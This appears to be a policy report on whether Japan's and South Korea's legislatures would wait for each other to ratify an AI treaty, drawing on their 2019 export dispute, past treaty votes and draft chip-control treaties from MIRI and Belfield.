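Press reports made the arrangement sound stricter. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue* describes it as mandating an emergency meeting within five days and omits the exception. The fact sheet's wording suggests a political undertaking rather than a legal one. It uses "participants" and "will", which governments usually choose over "parties" and "shall" when they do not mean to bind themselves in law. It mentions no penalty or tribunal.

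After the Andong summit, the trade ministries added to this in METI's *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026). They said they would "jointly explore" several actions and start an Industry and Trade Policy Dialogue between high-ranking officials. The release mentions "refraining from imposing unnecessary export restrictions", which Korea had wanted from Japan in 2019, but only in the part on crude oil and petroleum products, as one subject for talks between governments and companies. In the part on supply chains in general, the ministries promise closer cooperation and better crisis response but do not mention restrictions on chip materials.

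The foreign ministers of the United States, Japan and South Korea issued a broader statement in September 2026. They opposed "economic coercion" and arbitrary export restrictions, agreed to strengthen an early-warning system for supply problems and announced a new mechanism for consulting on economic security, according to IANS's *US, Japan, South Korea boost tech ties* (2026). Japan could sign this without criticising its own past conduct, since it had never accepted that the 2019 licences were arbitrary.

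### Whether anything prevents a repeat of 2019

No agreement reached since 2023 would legally stop Japan from tightening controls on chip-material exports to South Korea again, as it did in 2019. METI and the Cabinet still have the powers they used then and can use them without a vote in the Diet.

The supply-chain arrangement would change the first few days of a dispute like the one in 2019. Suppose METI announced on 1 July of some future year that EUV photoresist for South Korea would need an individual licence from 4 July, the same notice it gave in 2019. If Korea requested an emergency meeting that day, the ministries would have until 6 July to hold it, so the new rule could already be in force when officials met. Korea could comment and ask for consultations. Japan could make the same two arguments as in 2019, that the licences were necessary and that they did not restrict trade because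 officials would approve civilian orders. The arrangement, at least as the fact sheet describes it, gives nobody the power to decide who is right.

Korea could file a new complaint at the WTO, but Japan would raise the same security defence and there would still be no working appeals body. Korea could also threaten to leave GSOMIA again. The 2023 settlement did not change the pact's termination clause, so either country can still give notice to leave.

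Japan now has more to lose by restricting exports to South Korea again. Japanese suppliers lost most of their hydrogen fluoride sales to Korea after 2019 and did not get them back. After Takaichi said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to Japan (김, 2026, *일본인 62% "한국에 친근감" 역대 최고⋯86% 중국엔 냉랭*). If Japan wants its allies to condemn such measures, it has a reason to avoid anything that looks similar.

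On 23 October 2026 Lee told a delegation from the Japan Business Federation that cooperation on supply chains for advanced industries was essential, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for closer S. Korea-Japan supply chain cooperation* (2026). The delegation included the chairman of Sumitomo Chemical, which makes photoresist.

A future government could set aside these reasons for restraint. An Assembly member who wanted a legal guarantee would still have to look for it in an AI treaty, for instance in a clause limiting export restrictions between its parties.

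### Labour payments, the islands and seafood

The compensation plan covered the awards that existed in March 2023 and included a promise to cover later ones. Most of the first 15 plaintiffs or their families accepted the foundation's money, but several refused because they wanted payment and an apology from the companies. The foundation tried to discharge these debts by depositing the money with Korean courts, but court officials rejected the deposits. Two of the surviving plaintiffs who had first refused the money accepted it in October 2024. Meanwhile, the courts kept ruling in favor of new plaintiffs, which increased the amount the foundation needed to raise.

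One plaintiff did receive a Japanese company's money. The shipbuilder Hitachi Zosen had deposited 60 million won with a Korean court in 2019 to protect its property from seizure, and the court released the deposit to the plaintiff in February 2024. Tokyo protested that this violated the 1965 agreement. The sum was tiny, but the dispute could return if the foundation ran short or enough plaintiffs refused its money. Plaintiffs' lawyers could then ask courts to sell Japanese companies' shares, as they did before Japan imposed its trade measures in 2019.

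South Korea controls the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and stations police there. Japan also claims them, and neither government could give up its claim without serious political damage at home. Ordinarily the two governments protest and then continue their other dealings.

An incident on the day of the Manila summit showed how quickly the islands can become an issue in an unrelated matter. Immigration officials at Tokyo's Haneda Airport refused entry to Cho Kuk, a former justice minister and a leading figure in the small Rebuilding Korea Party, who had come to speak at a university seminar. *Ex-justice minister Cho Kuk denied entry to Japan, Seoul expresses regret* (Park, 2026) reports that his party demanded an apology and said officials had questioned him twice, for 50 and 22 minutes, about matters unrelated to the visit.

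Japan cited its immigration law without naming the provision. Japanese law bars most foreigners who have been sentenced to a year or more in prison, and Cho had received a two-year sentence for fraud in his children's school admissions and for interfering with an official inspection. *From Dokdo singers to Cho Kuk* (Park, 2026) reported the next day that some Korean politicians suspected the real reason was his activities concerning Dokdo. Korea's foreign ministry protested and asked Japan to prevent a recurrence, but it also established that the conviction was the reason, according to the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo.

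The case supports both sides of the argument about mistrust. Korean politicians assumed a political motive within hours, much as they had in 2019, and this time the evidence was against them. Yet Lee and Takaichi held their summit as planned, and the foreign ministry corrected the story within two days.

Visits to Yasukuni, a wartime shrine in Tokyo, cause similar trouble. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, stayed away from a security forum in Seoul in September 2026 after his visit to the shrine drew Korean criticism. His deputy went instead and agreed with his Korean counterpart to keep expanding defence exchanges, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026).

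The third dispute is over South Korea's 2013 ban on all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures, including Fukushima, where a nuclear power station failed after the 2011 tsunami. Japan complained to the WTO that the ban was discriminatory and stricter than safety required. A panel largely agreed in 2018, but the Appellate Body overturned its main findings in April 2019, and South Korea kept the ban. Japan still asks South Korea to lift it.

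Korea and Japan have swapped roles in the fish dispute from those they had in the chemicals dispute. Korea restricts trade, says it is protecting its people and asks others to respect its judgement of the risk, while Japan asks for evidence. An AI treaty clause requiring parties to justify trade restrictions would therefore constrain both governments, and officials in each could think of a measure of their own that they would not want to defend.

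### What the newest polls measured

Public opinion has improved in both countries, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the question asked. The International House of Japan and EAI polled both publics online in July 2026. International House of Japan's *Favorable Views Toward South Korea Have Improved, but Trust Remains Low* (2026) summarises the Japanese answers, and 国際文化会館's *2026年 日韓国民意識調査* (2026) gives the institute's full questions and figures. Jiji Press' *Record 54 Pct of S. Koreans Have Good Impression of Japan* (2026) and 이's *한국인 절반 넘게 “일본 좋다”…13년 만에 최고치* (2026) report the Korean answers. The table also includes a Japanese Cabinet Office poll released in November, which 김 reports, and a Korean poll from February, Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026).

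| Question, in translation or paraphrase | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What impression do you have of South Korea? | 1,552 Japanese, July | 35.3% good, 44.1% not good (2025: 24.8% and 51.0%) |
| Do you think South Korea is a partner Japan can trust? | The same | 24.5% yes, 50.2% no |
| How do you feel about current relations between Japan and South Korea? | The same | 18.2% good, 52.5% normal, 29.3% bad |
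| Do you have a good impression of Japan? | 1,547 Koreans, July | 54.3% yes (2025: 52.4%) |
| Do you feel close to South Korea? | 1,424 Japanese, Cabinet Office | 61.8% yes (2025: 54.7%) |
| Are relations between Japan and South Korea good? | The same | 58.9% yes (2025: 49.2%) |
| How favourably do you see Japan, from 0 to 10? | 1,000 Koreans, February | 5.11, above the neutral 5 for the first time |

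In one Japanese poll 58.9% called relations good, compared with 18.2% in the July poll. Most of the gap probably comes from the answers offered. The July poll included "normal" as a middle option, and more than half of the respondents chose it. The previous year's poll had offered "neither or don't know" instead, and 31.7% called relations good and 40.7% bad. Both figures fell in 2026, so the new middle option seems to have drawn people from each side. The institute warns against comparing the two years on this question.

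A third survey, conducted by the Yomiuri and Hankook Ilbo newspapers in June 2026, had results similar to the Cabinet Office's. It found that 66% of Koreans and 59% of Japanese thought relations were good, the highest since 2010, with people aged 18 to 39 the most positive. 서울신문's *“한일관계 좋다” 응답 역대 최고…韓 66%·日 59%* (2026) also reports that Japanese trust in South Korea had risen. But trust was still low in the July poll, in which twice as many Japanese respondents distrusted South Korea as trusted it.

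The reasons people gave are more relevant to a possible AI treaty than the headline figures. The July poll asked the 685 Japanese respondents with a bad impression of South Korea to choose up to two reasons. Almost half chose anti-Japanese feeling in South Korea. The view that agreements and promises on forced labour and similar issues had not been properly kept was chosen by 35.9%, or about 16% of the whole sample. Only 2.3%, or some 16 people, chose wariness of an economic and technological rival.

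Distrust did not lead most respondents to reject cooperation. Asked how history affected cooperation, 17.6% said it would not progress until the two countries had sufficiently resolved their historical issues. Another 32.6% thought cooperating would bring a solution closer, 32.0% thought a solution unlikely either way, and the rest did not know.

None of these polls asked about AI treaties, and legislators do not simply follow surveys. If the views they recorded carry over to an AI treaty, a Diet member who wanted South Korea to ratify first would find more voters worried about broken promises than about chips, and little support for withholding all cooperation until the two countries had settled their disputes over history.

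## How the two legislatures have handled shared agreements since 1965

Past votes are better evidence than polls of how legislators would treat an AI treaty. Between 1965 and 2021, Japan and South Korea both accepted four agreements that bound, or were meant to bind, both countries. South Korea was first to accept the two bilateral agreements, and Japan was first to accept the two multilateral ones. Nothing indicates that either legislature made its approval conditional on the other's, although South Korea waited more than three years for the Diet to approve one of the agreements. Neither legislature seems to have voted on a fifth agreement, about supply chains.

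| Agreement | South Korea | Japan | Could it bind one country without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation treaty and claims agreement, 1965 | Assembly approval, 14 August 1965 | Diet approval, 11 December 1965 | No |
| Continental shelf agreement, 1974 | Assembly approval, 1974 | Diet approval, June 1977; law to carry it out, June 1978 | No |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | Ratification, 24 September 1999 | Ratification, 8 July 1997 | No |
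| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, 2020 | Assembly approval, 2 December 2021 | Diet approval, 28 April 2021 | Yes |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, 2023 | Apparently no vote | Apparently no vote | Yes |

### 1965: one treaty, two explanations

Korean opponents of the 1965 settlement called it humiliating, because they thought the money was too little and Japan had not properly apologised for its rule. Most opposition members had offered their resignations and stayed away when the Assembly voted on 14 August. The governing party passed the treaty by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

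The Japanese government took the agreements to the Diet that October. The Socialists, the largest opposition party, argued that a treaty with Seoul alone would deepen the division of Korea and draw Japan towards a military bloc. They also criticised their own government by citing the Korean debate, in which ministers had told the Assembly that the annexation treaties had never been valid, a claim Tokyo denied. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) forced the agreements through the lower house on 12 November, and the upper house approved them on 11 December.

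Japan voted four months after South Korea, but there is no sign that it had been waiting for South Korea's vote. South Korea took no legal risk by going first, because neither country would be bound until the two exchanged ratifications.

Because the Diet voted second in 1965, Japanese critics of the treaty had a useful public record of how the South Korean government understood the text. Members of either legislature might want the same advantage with an AI treaty, for instance to see how the other government had described inspectors' powers. This is an inference, and the 1965 case suggests the advantage is small. The Diet approved the treaty despite learning that the two governments read it differently, and in 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court relied on the Korean reading of colonial rule.

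### The shelf agreement the Diet held up

In January 1974 the two governments agreed to look for oil and gas together in a part of the East China Sea that both claimed, and to split the costs and output equally. The Assembly approved the agreement before the end of the year, but the Diet did not approve it until June 1977.

Opponents in Japan objected mainly to the boundary. Korea claimed seabed far south towards Japan, on the grounds that a state owns the seabed that naturally extends from its land. Negotiators at the United Nations were by then moving towards rules based on distance from the coast, which would have given Japan most of the area, so critics asked why Japan should share what it might soon own. China also claimed part of the shelf and protested.

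Japan's lower house approved the 1974 joint development agreement with South Korea in May 1977. The upper house did not vote, so the approval became final after 30 days. Japan still needed a law to license the drilling, and the 30-day rule does not apply to ordinary bills. The Diet did not pass that law until June 1978. The agreement took effect on 22 June, when the governments exchanged ratifications in Tokyo, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* (1974).

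The Diet approved a treaty with South Korea, but the treaty had no effect for another year because the bill to carry it out was not ready. An AI treaty could stall at the same point. But Japanese members in the 1970s held back because they doubted that the agreement was a good bargain, not because they were waiting for Korea, which had approved it long before.

Koreans may worry less about the delay than about what happened afterwards. Joint drilling required each government to license a company, so either could stop the work by not licensing one. In September 2024, shortly before the joint committee's first meeting since 1985, The Korea Times reported that progress had stalled from the 1990s because of Japan's reluctance. Japan has said it lost interest because early exploration was disappointing, but some Korean officials suspect that it is waiting for the agreement to end.

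Either side has been able to give notice of termination since 22 June 2025, as The Korea Times noted at the time. The notice period is three years, so the agreement could end on 22 June 2028 at the earliest. It continues unless one side ends it, although press reports often say that it "expires" on that date. A notice given in December 2026 would take effect only in December 2029. The Korean government fears that Tokyo will end the agreement and claim a larger part of the zone under newer rules, according to the South China Morning Post. The National Interest's *A Ticking Time Bomb in the East China Sea* warns of damage to the wider relationship.

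This history could discourage an Assembly member. Korea approved the agreement first, Japan took years to follow, and then one side's inaction was enough to keep it idle. Waiting for the Diet to approve an AI treaty would protect Korea only against the delay. A treaty that relied on joint inspections could still fail after both countries had ratified it, if either government could block the inspections by not appointing anyone.

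### The test-ban treaty and its 44 required parties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only after 44 named states, including Japan and South Korea, have ratified it, and would do so 180 days after the last of them deposited its ratification. The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

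The rule gives every required party a veto, but it also removes the fear of being bound alone. Japan could ratify in July 1997 knowing that the ban would not bind it until South Korea, China and North Korea had ratified as well. Japan and South Korea signed on the same day in September 1996, and South Korea ratified a little over two years after Japan did.

Korea's delay probably had little to do with Japan, which had already ratified. Seoul also did not wait for North Korea, which had not even signed, although the treaty could not take effect without it. The timing suggests that Seoul wanted to ratify before the first conference of ratifying states. The treaty provides for such a conference if it is not in force three years after opening for signature. Korea deposited its ratification on the third anniversary of that opening, and the conference met in Vienna two weeks later.

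The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. If an AI treaty could take effect only after both Japan and South Korea ratified it, neither legislature would need to wait for the other to avoid being bound first. But if the treaty also required ratification by a list of other countries, one that neither Japan nor South Korea can influence could keep it from taking effect for decades.

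### RCEP, approved twice during the export dispute

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) is a trade agreement among 15 countries: the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Australia, China, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The governments signed it on 15 November 2020. It was the first free-trade agreement between Japan and South Korea.

It is the closest test of whether the two legislatures would wait for each other. Most of Japan's export controls and Korea's WTO complaint remained in place throughout 2021. In January 2021 a Seoul court also ordered the Japanese state to compensate women whom its army had forced into military brothels. Each legislature therefore had plenty of grounds for making a treaty depend on the other country's conduct.

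RCEP's rules also allowed either country to wait. The agreement was to take effect once six ASEAN members and three of the other five countries had ratified it, and only among those that had. Neither Japan nor South Korea had to be one of the three, so the agreement could bind one of them without the other.

#### The Diet votes first

Japan's lower house opened its debate on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) on 2 April 2021, with the government seeking early approval, according to Jiji Press' *RCEP承認案が審議入り 中韓両国と初の協定* (2021). The lower house approved the agreement on 15 April and the upper house on 28 April, as Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Diet approves Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement (RCEP)* reports. The process took 26 days. South Korea's government had not yet sent the text to the National Assembly.

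The objections reported in the press were about food. In the lower house's foreign affairs committee on 9 April, Takaaki Tamura of the Japanese Communist Party blamed free trade for the fall in Japan's food self-sufficiency to 38%, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP* (2021). When the upper house voted on RCEP, the LDP and its partner Komeito supplied the majority, the Communists voted against and farmers' groups protested near the Diet building, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japanese family farmers protest Diet approval of RCEP* (2021). The government had already met part of the farmers' case in the negotiations by keeping rice, wheat, beef and pork, dairy products and sugar out of the tariff cuts, according to Jiji Press' *RCEP、国会で承認 世界経済3割の巨大貿易圏* (2021).

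These accounts include no demand that Japan wait for South Korea or withhold approval until Seoul dropped the WTO case. But they are short news items and reports from a party paper, so they are weak evidence of what members did not say. Somebody may well have raised Korea in committee, which could be checked in the Diet's minutes. Much stronger evidence is that the Diet approved the agreement without knowing when the Assembly would vote, and that Japan deposited its ratification before Korea did.

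#### The Assembly follows seven months later

Korean negotiators had dealt with some of their country's worries about Japan before the RCEP signing. According to Moon, in *Korea Finalizes RCEP Signing... Concerns Over Korea-Japan FTA Impact and US-China Risks*, they protected cars, machinery and materials from Japanese competition. The tariff schedules therefore already reflected caution about Japan when the Assembly received the text.

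The governing Democratic Party welcomed the signing. Its leader, Lee Nak-yon, called RCEP a stepping stone to greater achievements, according to Jeon's *Welcoming the RCEP Signing as a "Stepping Stone for Greater Achievements"*. Fifteen months earlier, as prime minister, Lee had promised to take Japan to the WTO over the export curbs. He evidently saw no contradiction between challenging Japan at the WTO and joining a trade agreement with it.

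South Korea's government sent the RCEP agreement to the National Assembly on 1 October 2021, according to Kim's *Government Submits RCEP Ratification Consent Bill to National Assembly*. Yoo's *'World's Largest FTA' RCEP Ratification Bill in National Assembly* reports that the full Assembly approved it on 2 December. Korea deposited its ratification the next day.

Korea's delay was more likely due to its own legal requirements than to waiting for Japan. Korean law requires the government to attach an assessment of a trade agreement's effects and a plan to support the industries it would harm. Japan had finished well before the Assembly began, which is consistent with Korea waiting, but waiting for the Diet's vote on 28 April would not explain why the Korean government took another five months to send the bill.

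The delay also meant that Korean exporters got RCEP's lower tariffs a month late. By 2 November, six ASEAN members and four other countries, including Japan, had ratified the agreement, which set its start for 1 January 2022, according to ASEAN's *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) agreement to enter into force* (2021). Korea was not among them, and the agreement took effect there on 1 February, according to METI's *The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) Agreement will enter into force* (2021).

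#### Whether anyone linked RCEP to the export curbs

An Assembly member who wanted to link RCEP's ratification to the export dispute could have argued that Korea should not open its market to Japanese goods while Japan was restricting chemicals that Korean factories needed. RCEP offered little relief from those restrictions. It has a rule against export restrictions, but the rule preserves existing WTO rights and obligations, and the agreement also has a security exception. Japan could have made the same defence under RCEP that it was already making at the WTO.

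The Assembly condemned the curbs without a dissenting vote in August 2019. Two years later, with most of them still in force, it approved RCEP 62 days after receiving the bill. It did not make Japan lift the curbs first, and Korea ratified without any public concession from Tokyo on them. Individual members may have complained about Japan during those 62 days, and the Assembly's minutes could show it.

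RCEP was an imperfect way for Korea to punish Japan, because refusing to ratify it would also have hurt Korea's trade with 13 other countries. That harm would have been smaller than it seems, because Korea already had trade agreements with ASEAN, China, Australia and New Zealand. Much of what RCEP added for Korea was its new terms with Japan.

In 2021 the Diet showed that it was willing to approve an agreement before the Assembly did, even during a bitter dispute and when the agreement could bind Japan without binding South Korea. The Assembly showed that it was willing to enter an agreement with Japan while the dispute continued, but it did not have to decide whether to go first because Japan had already approved the agreement. The Assembly had gone first in 1965 and 1974, but those agreements could not bind South Korea without binding Japan. No case in this history shows the Assembly accepting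 the risk of being bound alone, as the Diet did in 2021.

### The supply-chain agreement that bypassed both legislatures

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework is a group of 14 countries that the United States set up in 2022. Its members signed a supply chain agreement on 14 November 2023, after Japan and South Korea had settled the export dispute. It creates a network through which a member facing a shortage can ask the others for help, and a council that draws up plans for important goods. The agreement needed five ratifications to take effect.

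Neither legislature appears to have voted on the IPEF Supply Chain Agreement, which took effect on 24 February 2024 after Japan and four other countries became the first to complete their procedures. The Diet sat for only about a month between the signing and late January, when the fifth country finished, which left little time for both houses to debate a treaty. The agreement also cut no tariffs and seems to have required no new Japanese law, so the Cabinet could conclude it alone. It took effect for South Korea that April, apparently after approval by only the cabinet and the President. Seoul had concluded GSOMIA, its intelligence pact with Japan, in the same way in 2016.

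Japan and South Korea could also conclude an AI agreement without a vote in either legislature if it promised only consultation and shared warnings. It would be much harder to avoid votes in the Diet and the National Assembly if the agreement required the countries to admit inspectors or refuse chip exports. The risk that each legislature will wait for the other therefore arises mainly with agreements strong enough to limit what companies do. This follows from the approval rules but has not yet been tested on an AI agreement.

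### Korea's bid for the Pacific trade pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement with deeper commitments than the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP). Japan led the effort to save the deal after the United States withdrew from the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017. All 12 current members must approve a new one, so Japan can block South Korea from joining.

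Korea has hesitated over the CPTPP for years, mostly because of its own farmers. According to Lee (2021), *Gov't CPTPP push to drag on until presidential election*, the government was avoiding the subject in December 2021, the month the Assembly approved RCEP, for fear of losing rural votes in the coming presidential election.

In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung's government seemed ready to apply to join the CPTPP. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that Seoul would announce its decision by the end of the month and that Tokyo was likely to support it, as relayed by 이 (2026), in *韓, 이달말 CPTPP 가입신청 발표 조율 중…수산물 규제는 별도*. The main bilateral obstacle was South Korea's ban on seafood from the Fukushima area, which the two governments planned to discuss separately. Japan did not make lifting the ban a condition of entry. But Korean officials thought that Japan might turn against the bid if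 the seafood talks stalled, according to 观察者网's *日媒：韩国将申请加入CPTPP，日本将予以支持* (2026).

On 8 October Lee ordered the government not to apply to join the CPTPP in 2026, to allow more discussion with farmers and fishers (The Korea Times, *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year*, 2026). On 26 October he said that talks were unlikely to finish before his term ends in June 2030 (Yi, *Korea unlikely to join CPTPP by 2030*, 2026). He still considers joining "unavoidable" for a country that depends on trade (Korea Pro, *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable*, 2026).

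A government assessment that Yi cites helps to explain Lee's caution. It projects average annual losses over the first 15 years of 710 billion won in farming, 81.7 billion in fisheries and 60.6 billion in forestry. Manufacturing would gain 6.3 trillion to 6.7 trillion won a year, at least seven times the combined losses. But the losses would fall on well-organised groups, and Lee gave way to them even though Japan was expected to help.

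South Korea's bid to join the CPTPP could eventually lead to a direct Diet vote on its entry. When the United Kingdom joined, the existing members agreed to its entry and then ratified a separate document setting out the terms, which the Diet approved in 2023. If South Korea's entry followed the same pattern, Diet members could ask for its seafood ban to be lifted before they voted. That would be the closest either legislature has come since 1965 to making its approval depend on the other country. Korean officials, however, are reportedly worried about the Japanese government, which could block the bid long before it reached the Diet.

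### Trade votes and a vote on AI limits

RCEP rewarded countries that ratified early, because their exporters got lower tariffs sooner. A treaty limiting AI could do the opposite if it bound each country as soon as it ratified, because the first might have to refuse orders for chips or memory while its neighbour's companies kept selling. Legislators who saw no reason to wait in 2021 might see one in that case. This is an inference about incentives, and it would not apply to a treaty that took effect for both countries on the same day.

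None of the trade agreements opened chip factories to inspection. In ratifying RCEP, the Assembly had to accept more Japanese imports, but it did not have to decide whether foreign inspectors could enter a Samsung plant or whether what they saw might reach a Japanese competitor. The test-ban treaty allows inspections on a member's territory, but only to find out whether someone has set off a nuclear explosion. Neither Japan nor South Korea had a test programme to give up, and ratifying the treaty did not expose a valuable industry in either country.

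Party strength matters as well. In 2021, the governments had majorities in both houses of the Diet and in the Assembly, so a few members demanding delay could not have stopped RCEP. When the shelf agreement came to its decisive vote in 1977, an election a few months earlier had left the LDP with barely half the seats in the lower house, and the opposition could use up time. A weak government in either country would predict delay on an AI treaty better than the state of relations between them.

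The shelf agreement is also the only one of the five that divided control of a resource both countries wanted, and the Diet took by far the longest to approve it. An AI treaty that restricted HBM or photoresist would be more like the shelf agreement than like a tariff agreement, because legislators would be deciding who controls a scarce resource.

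## What an AI treaty would ask of Japan and South Korea

As of December 2026, no treaty obliges chipmaking countries to limit AI, so neither legislature has a text to debate. But researchers have drafted treaties that show which Japanese and Korean factories inspectors would want to enter, and when one country might have to stop selling to the other.

### Where each country stands now

The closest thing to a global AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which does not limit chips or computing power. Japan helped negotiate it and signed it on 11 February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no Japanese ratification in June 2026. South Korea was not one of the eleven non-member states that Irish Tech News lists as negotiators. According to the Council of Europe,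 other non-member states can join only after the convention enters into force, which takes five ratifications, including three by Council members. The June list gave no date of entry into force, so South Korea probably could not have joined by then.

The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI.

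Few countries have national laws on which a stricter treaty could build. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared places that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found no binding requirement outside the European Union for developers to have their models evaluated. If Japan and South Korea follow that pattern, a treaty limiting the training of AI models would require both legislatures to pass new laws.

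### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the articles now.

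The draft bans using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. To enforce this, governments would move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to one of those buildings.

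An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body beneath it would do the tracking. Article VI, on chip production, would affect Japan and South Korea most:

- Inspectors would monitor the making of HBM and processors, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would stop at any plant they could not monitor.
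- The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. Sales of machines for making those chips would need the council's consent, which would depend on whether the buyer's country might divert the machines or leave the agreement.
- Members would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips, or machines for making them, to countries outside. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other advanced chips or the machines for making those.
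- The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

The draft is unclear on whether these rules cover materials. Its definition of manufacturing equipment names machines, such as those for lithography and etching, and leaves the full list to an unwritten annex. Photoresist is not mentioned. But Article VI also calls for monitoring of "key inputs to chip production", and in a later essay MIRI wrote that outsiders would face restrictions on "inputs and raw materials". Japan's leverage over South Korea comes largely from materials, so the annex would matter more to these two countries than most of the articles.

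Article VIII restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and their components. Officials would decide which projects to supervise and which to ban. The rule might cover both each new generation of HBM and a photoresist that let factories draw finer circuits. South Korea would then accept limits on how it develops its most valuable industry, whatever Japan did.

The draft has no entry-into-force clause. Some deadlines run from entry into force, such as the 120 days members have to declare and gather their chips, but no article specifies what would bring the treaty into force or names a state that must ratify it. The commentary says only that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes a deal between those two that other countries join later. Japan and South Korea are therefore not required parties, and either could be bound without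 the other.

A country that ratified first and regretted it would find it hard to leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, either send its machines for making advanced chips abroad to places the council had approved or disable them permanently. Under the draft, any chip with features of 28 nanometres or finer is advanced. That includes modern memory, so Samsung and SK Hynix could lose most of their factories if South Korea withdrew. South Korea used a notice to leave GSOMIA as a bargaining threat in 2019, but it could not do the same with this treaty. That might reassure members of the Diet but would give the National Assembly a strong reason to be cautious before voting.

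### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online July 2025) proposes a narrower arrangement. Companies would continue developing advanced AI under supervision, and a new International AI Agency would set safeguards and check that countries followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The proposal follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to meet international safeguards.

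The proposal builds on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Belfield points out that the controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because companies there and in the United States dominate the hardest steps of chip production. An agreement could therefore start with that small group. Japan and South Korea also belong to the network of government AI safety institutes, which Belfield thinks could grow into the agency.

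The agreement would come in four phases:

1. Companies would give each advanced chip an identity number and report its transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin, none of them Japanese or Korean.
2. Auditors would make random checks on suppliers, from chip factories to data centres.
3. Manufacturers would build security features into the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
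4. Members would withhold chips from countries that had not joined the agency.

The rules would cover only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. Belfield and co-authors estimate that such chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. If South Korea were outside the agreement, it would lose access to the best processors, but probably not to photoresist. The ban would end once the agency found the country compliant.

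Belfield acknowledges that buyers would try to smuggle chips, that China might see the agreement as hostile, and that countries without chips might resent it as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Japan and South Korea would have more influence over this agreement than over MIRI's. They are two of the few indispensable suppliers, so they could bargain over the text before their legislatures voted. Under MIRI's draft, they would join an agreement that the United States and China already ran, and they might have to accept its terms as written or stay out.

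### Four cases

The table shows what might follow for Japan and South Korea if the United States and China brought MIRI's draft into force as written. All of it is inference from the draft's terms and the structure of the chip market.

| Who joins | Where inspectors go | Who could lose supplies | Who might gain sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Chip plants and large data centres in both countries | South Korea, if the council blocked a sale of Japanese machines | Chinese or American rivals, if they learned from inspections |
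| Only Japan | Japan | South Korea: AI chips, chip-making machines and perhaps materials | Micron and CXMT, in memory |
| Only South Korea | South Korea | Japan: AI chips and perhaps HBM. South Korea: materials, if Japan retaliated | Japanese machine makers, in other countries outside |
| Neither | Neither country | Both: AI chips and machines from member countries | Micron and CXMT, in member countries |

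#### Both join

Inspectors would enter Samsung's and SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants, and Korean legislators would want to know who would read their reports. Japan could ask for a short-notice inspection of a Korean site, but the United States and China would both have to approve it. South Korea would then have 24 hours to open the site, though it could reject individual inspectors. The inspectors would report to the Executive Council, on which Japan has no seat.

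The Korean companies have a Chinese rival, CXMT, and Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered. A National Assembly member worried about trade secrets would therefore have more reason to fear leaks to China than to Japan.

The treaty could also make trade between the two countries harder. If the annex counted machines for HBM as machines for AI chips, a Japanese company could not sell one to SK Hynix until Washington and Beijing agreed. Both governments would have to consider whether South Korea might leave the treaty, and its 2019 notice to end GSOMIA would be an obvious piece of evidence.

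#### Only Japan joins

This case would come closest to repeating 2019. Japan would normally have to refuse to sell South Korea machines for making AI chips, and would need permission to sell it machines for other advanced chips. If the annex listed photoresist, Japan might have to refuse to sell that too.

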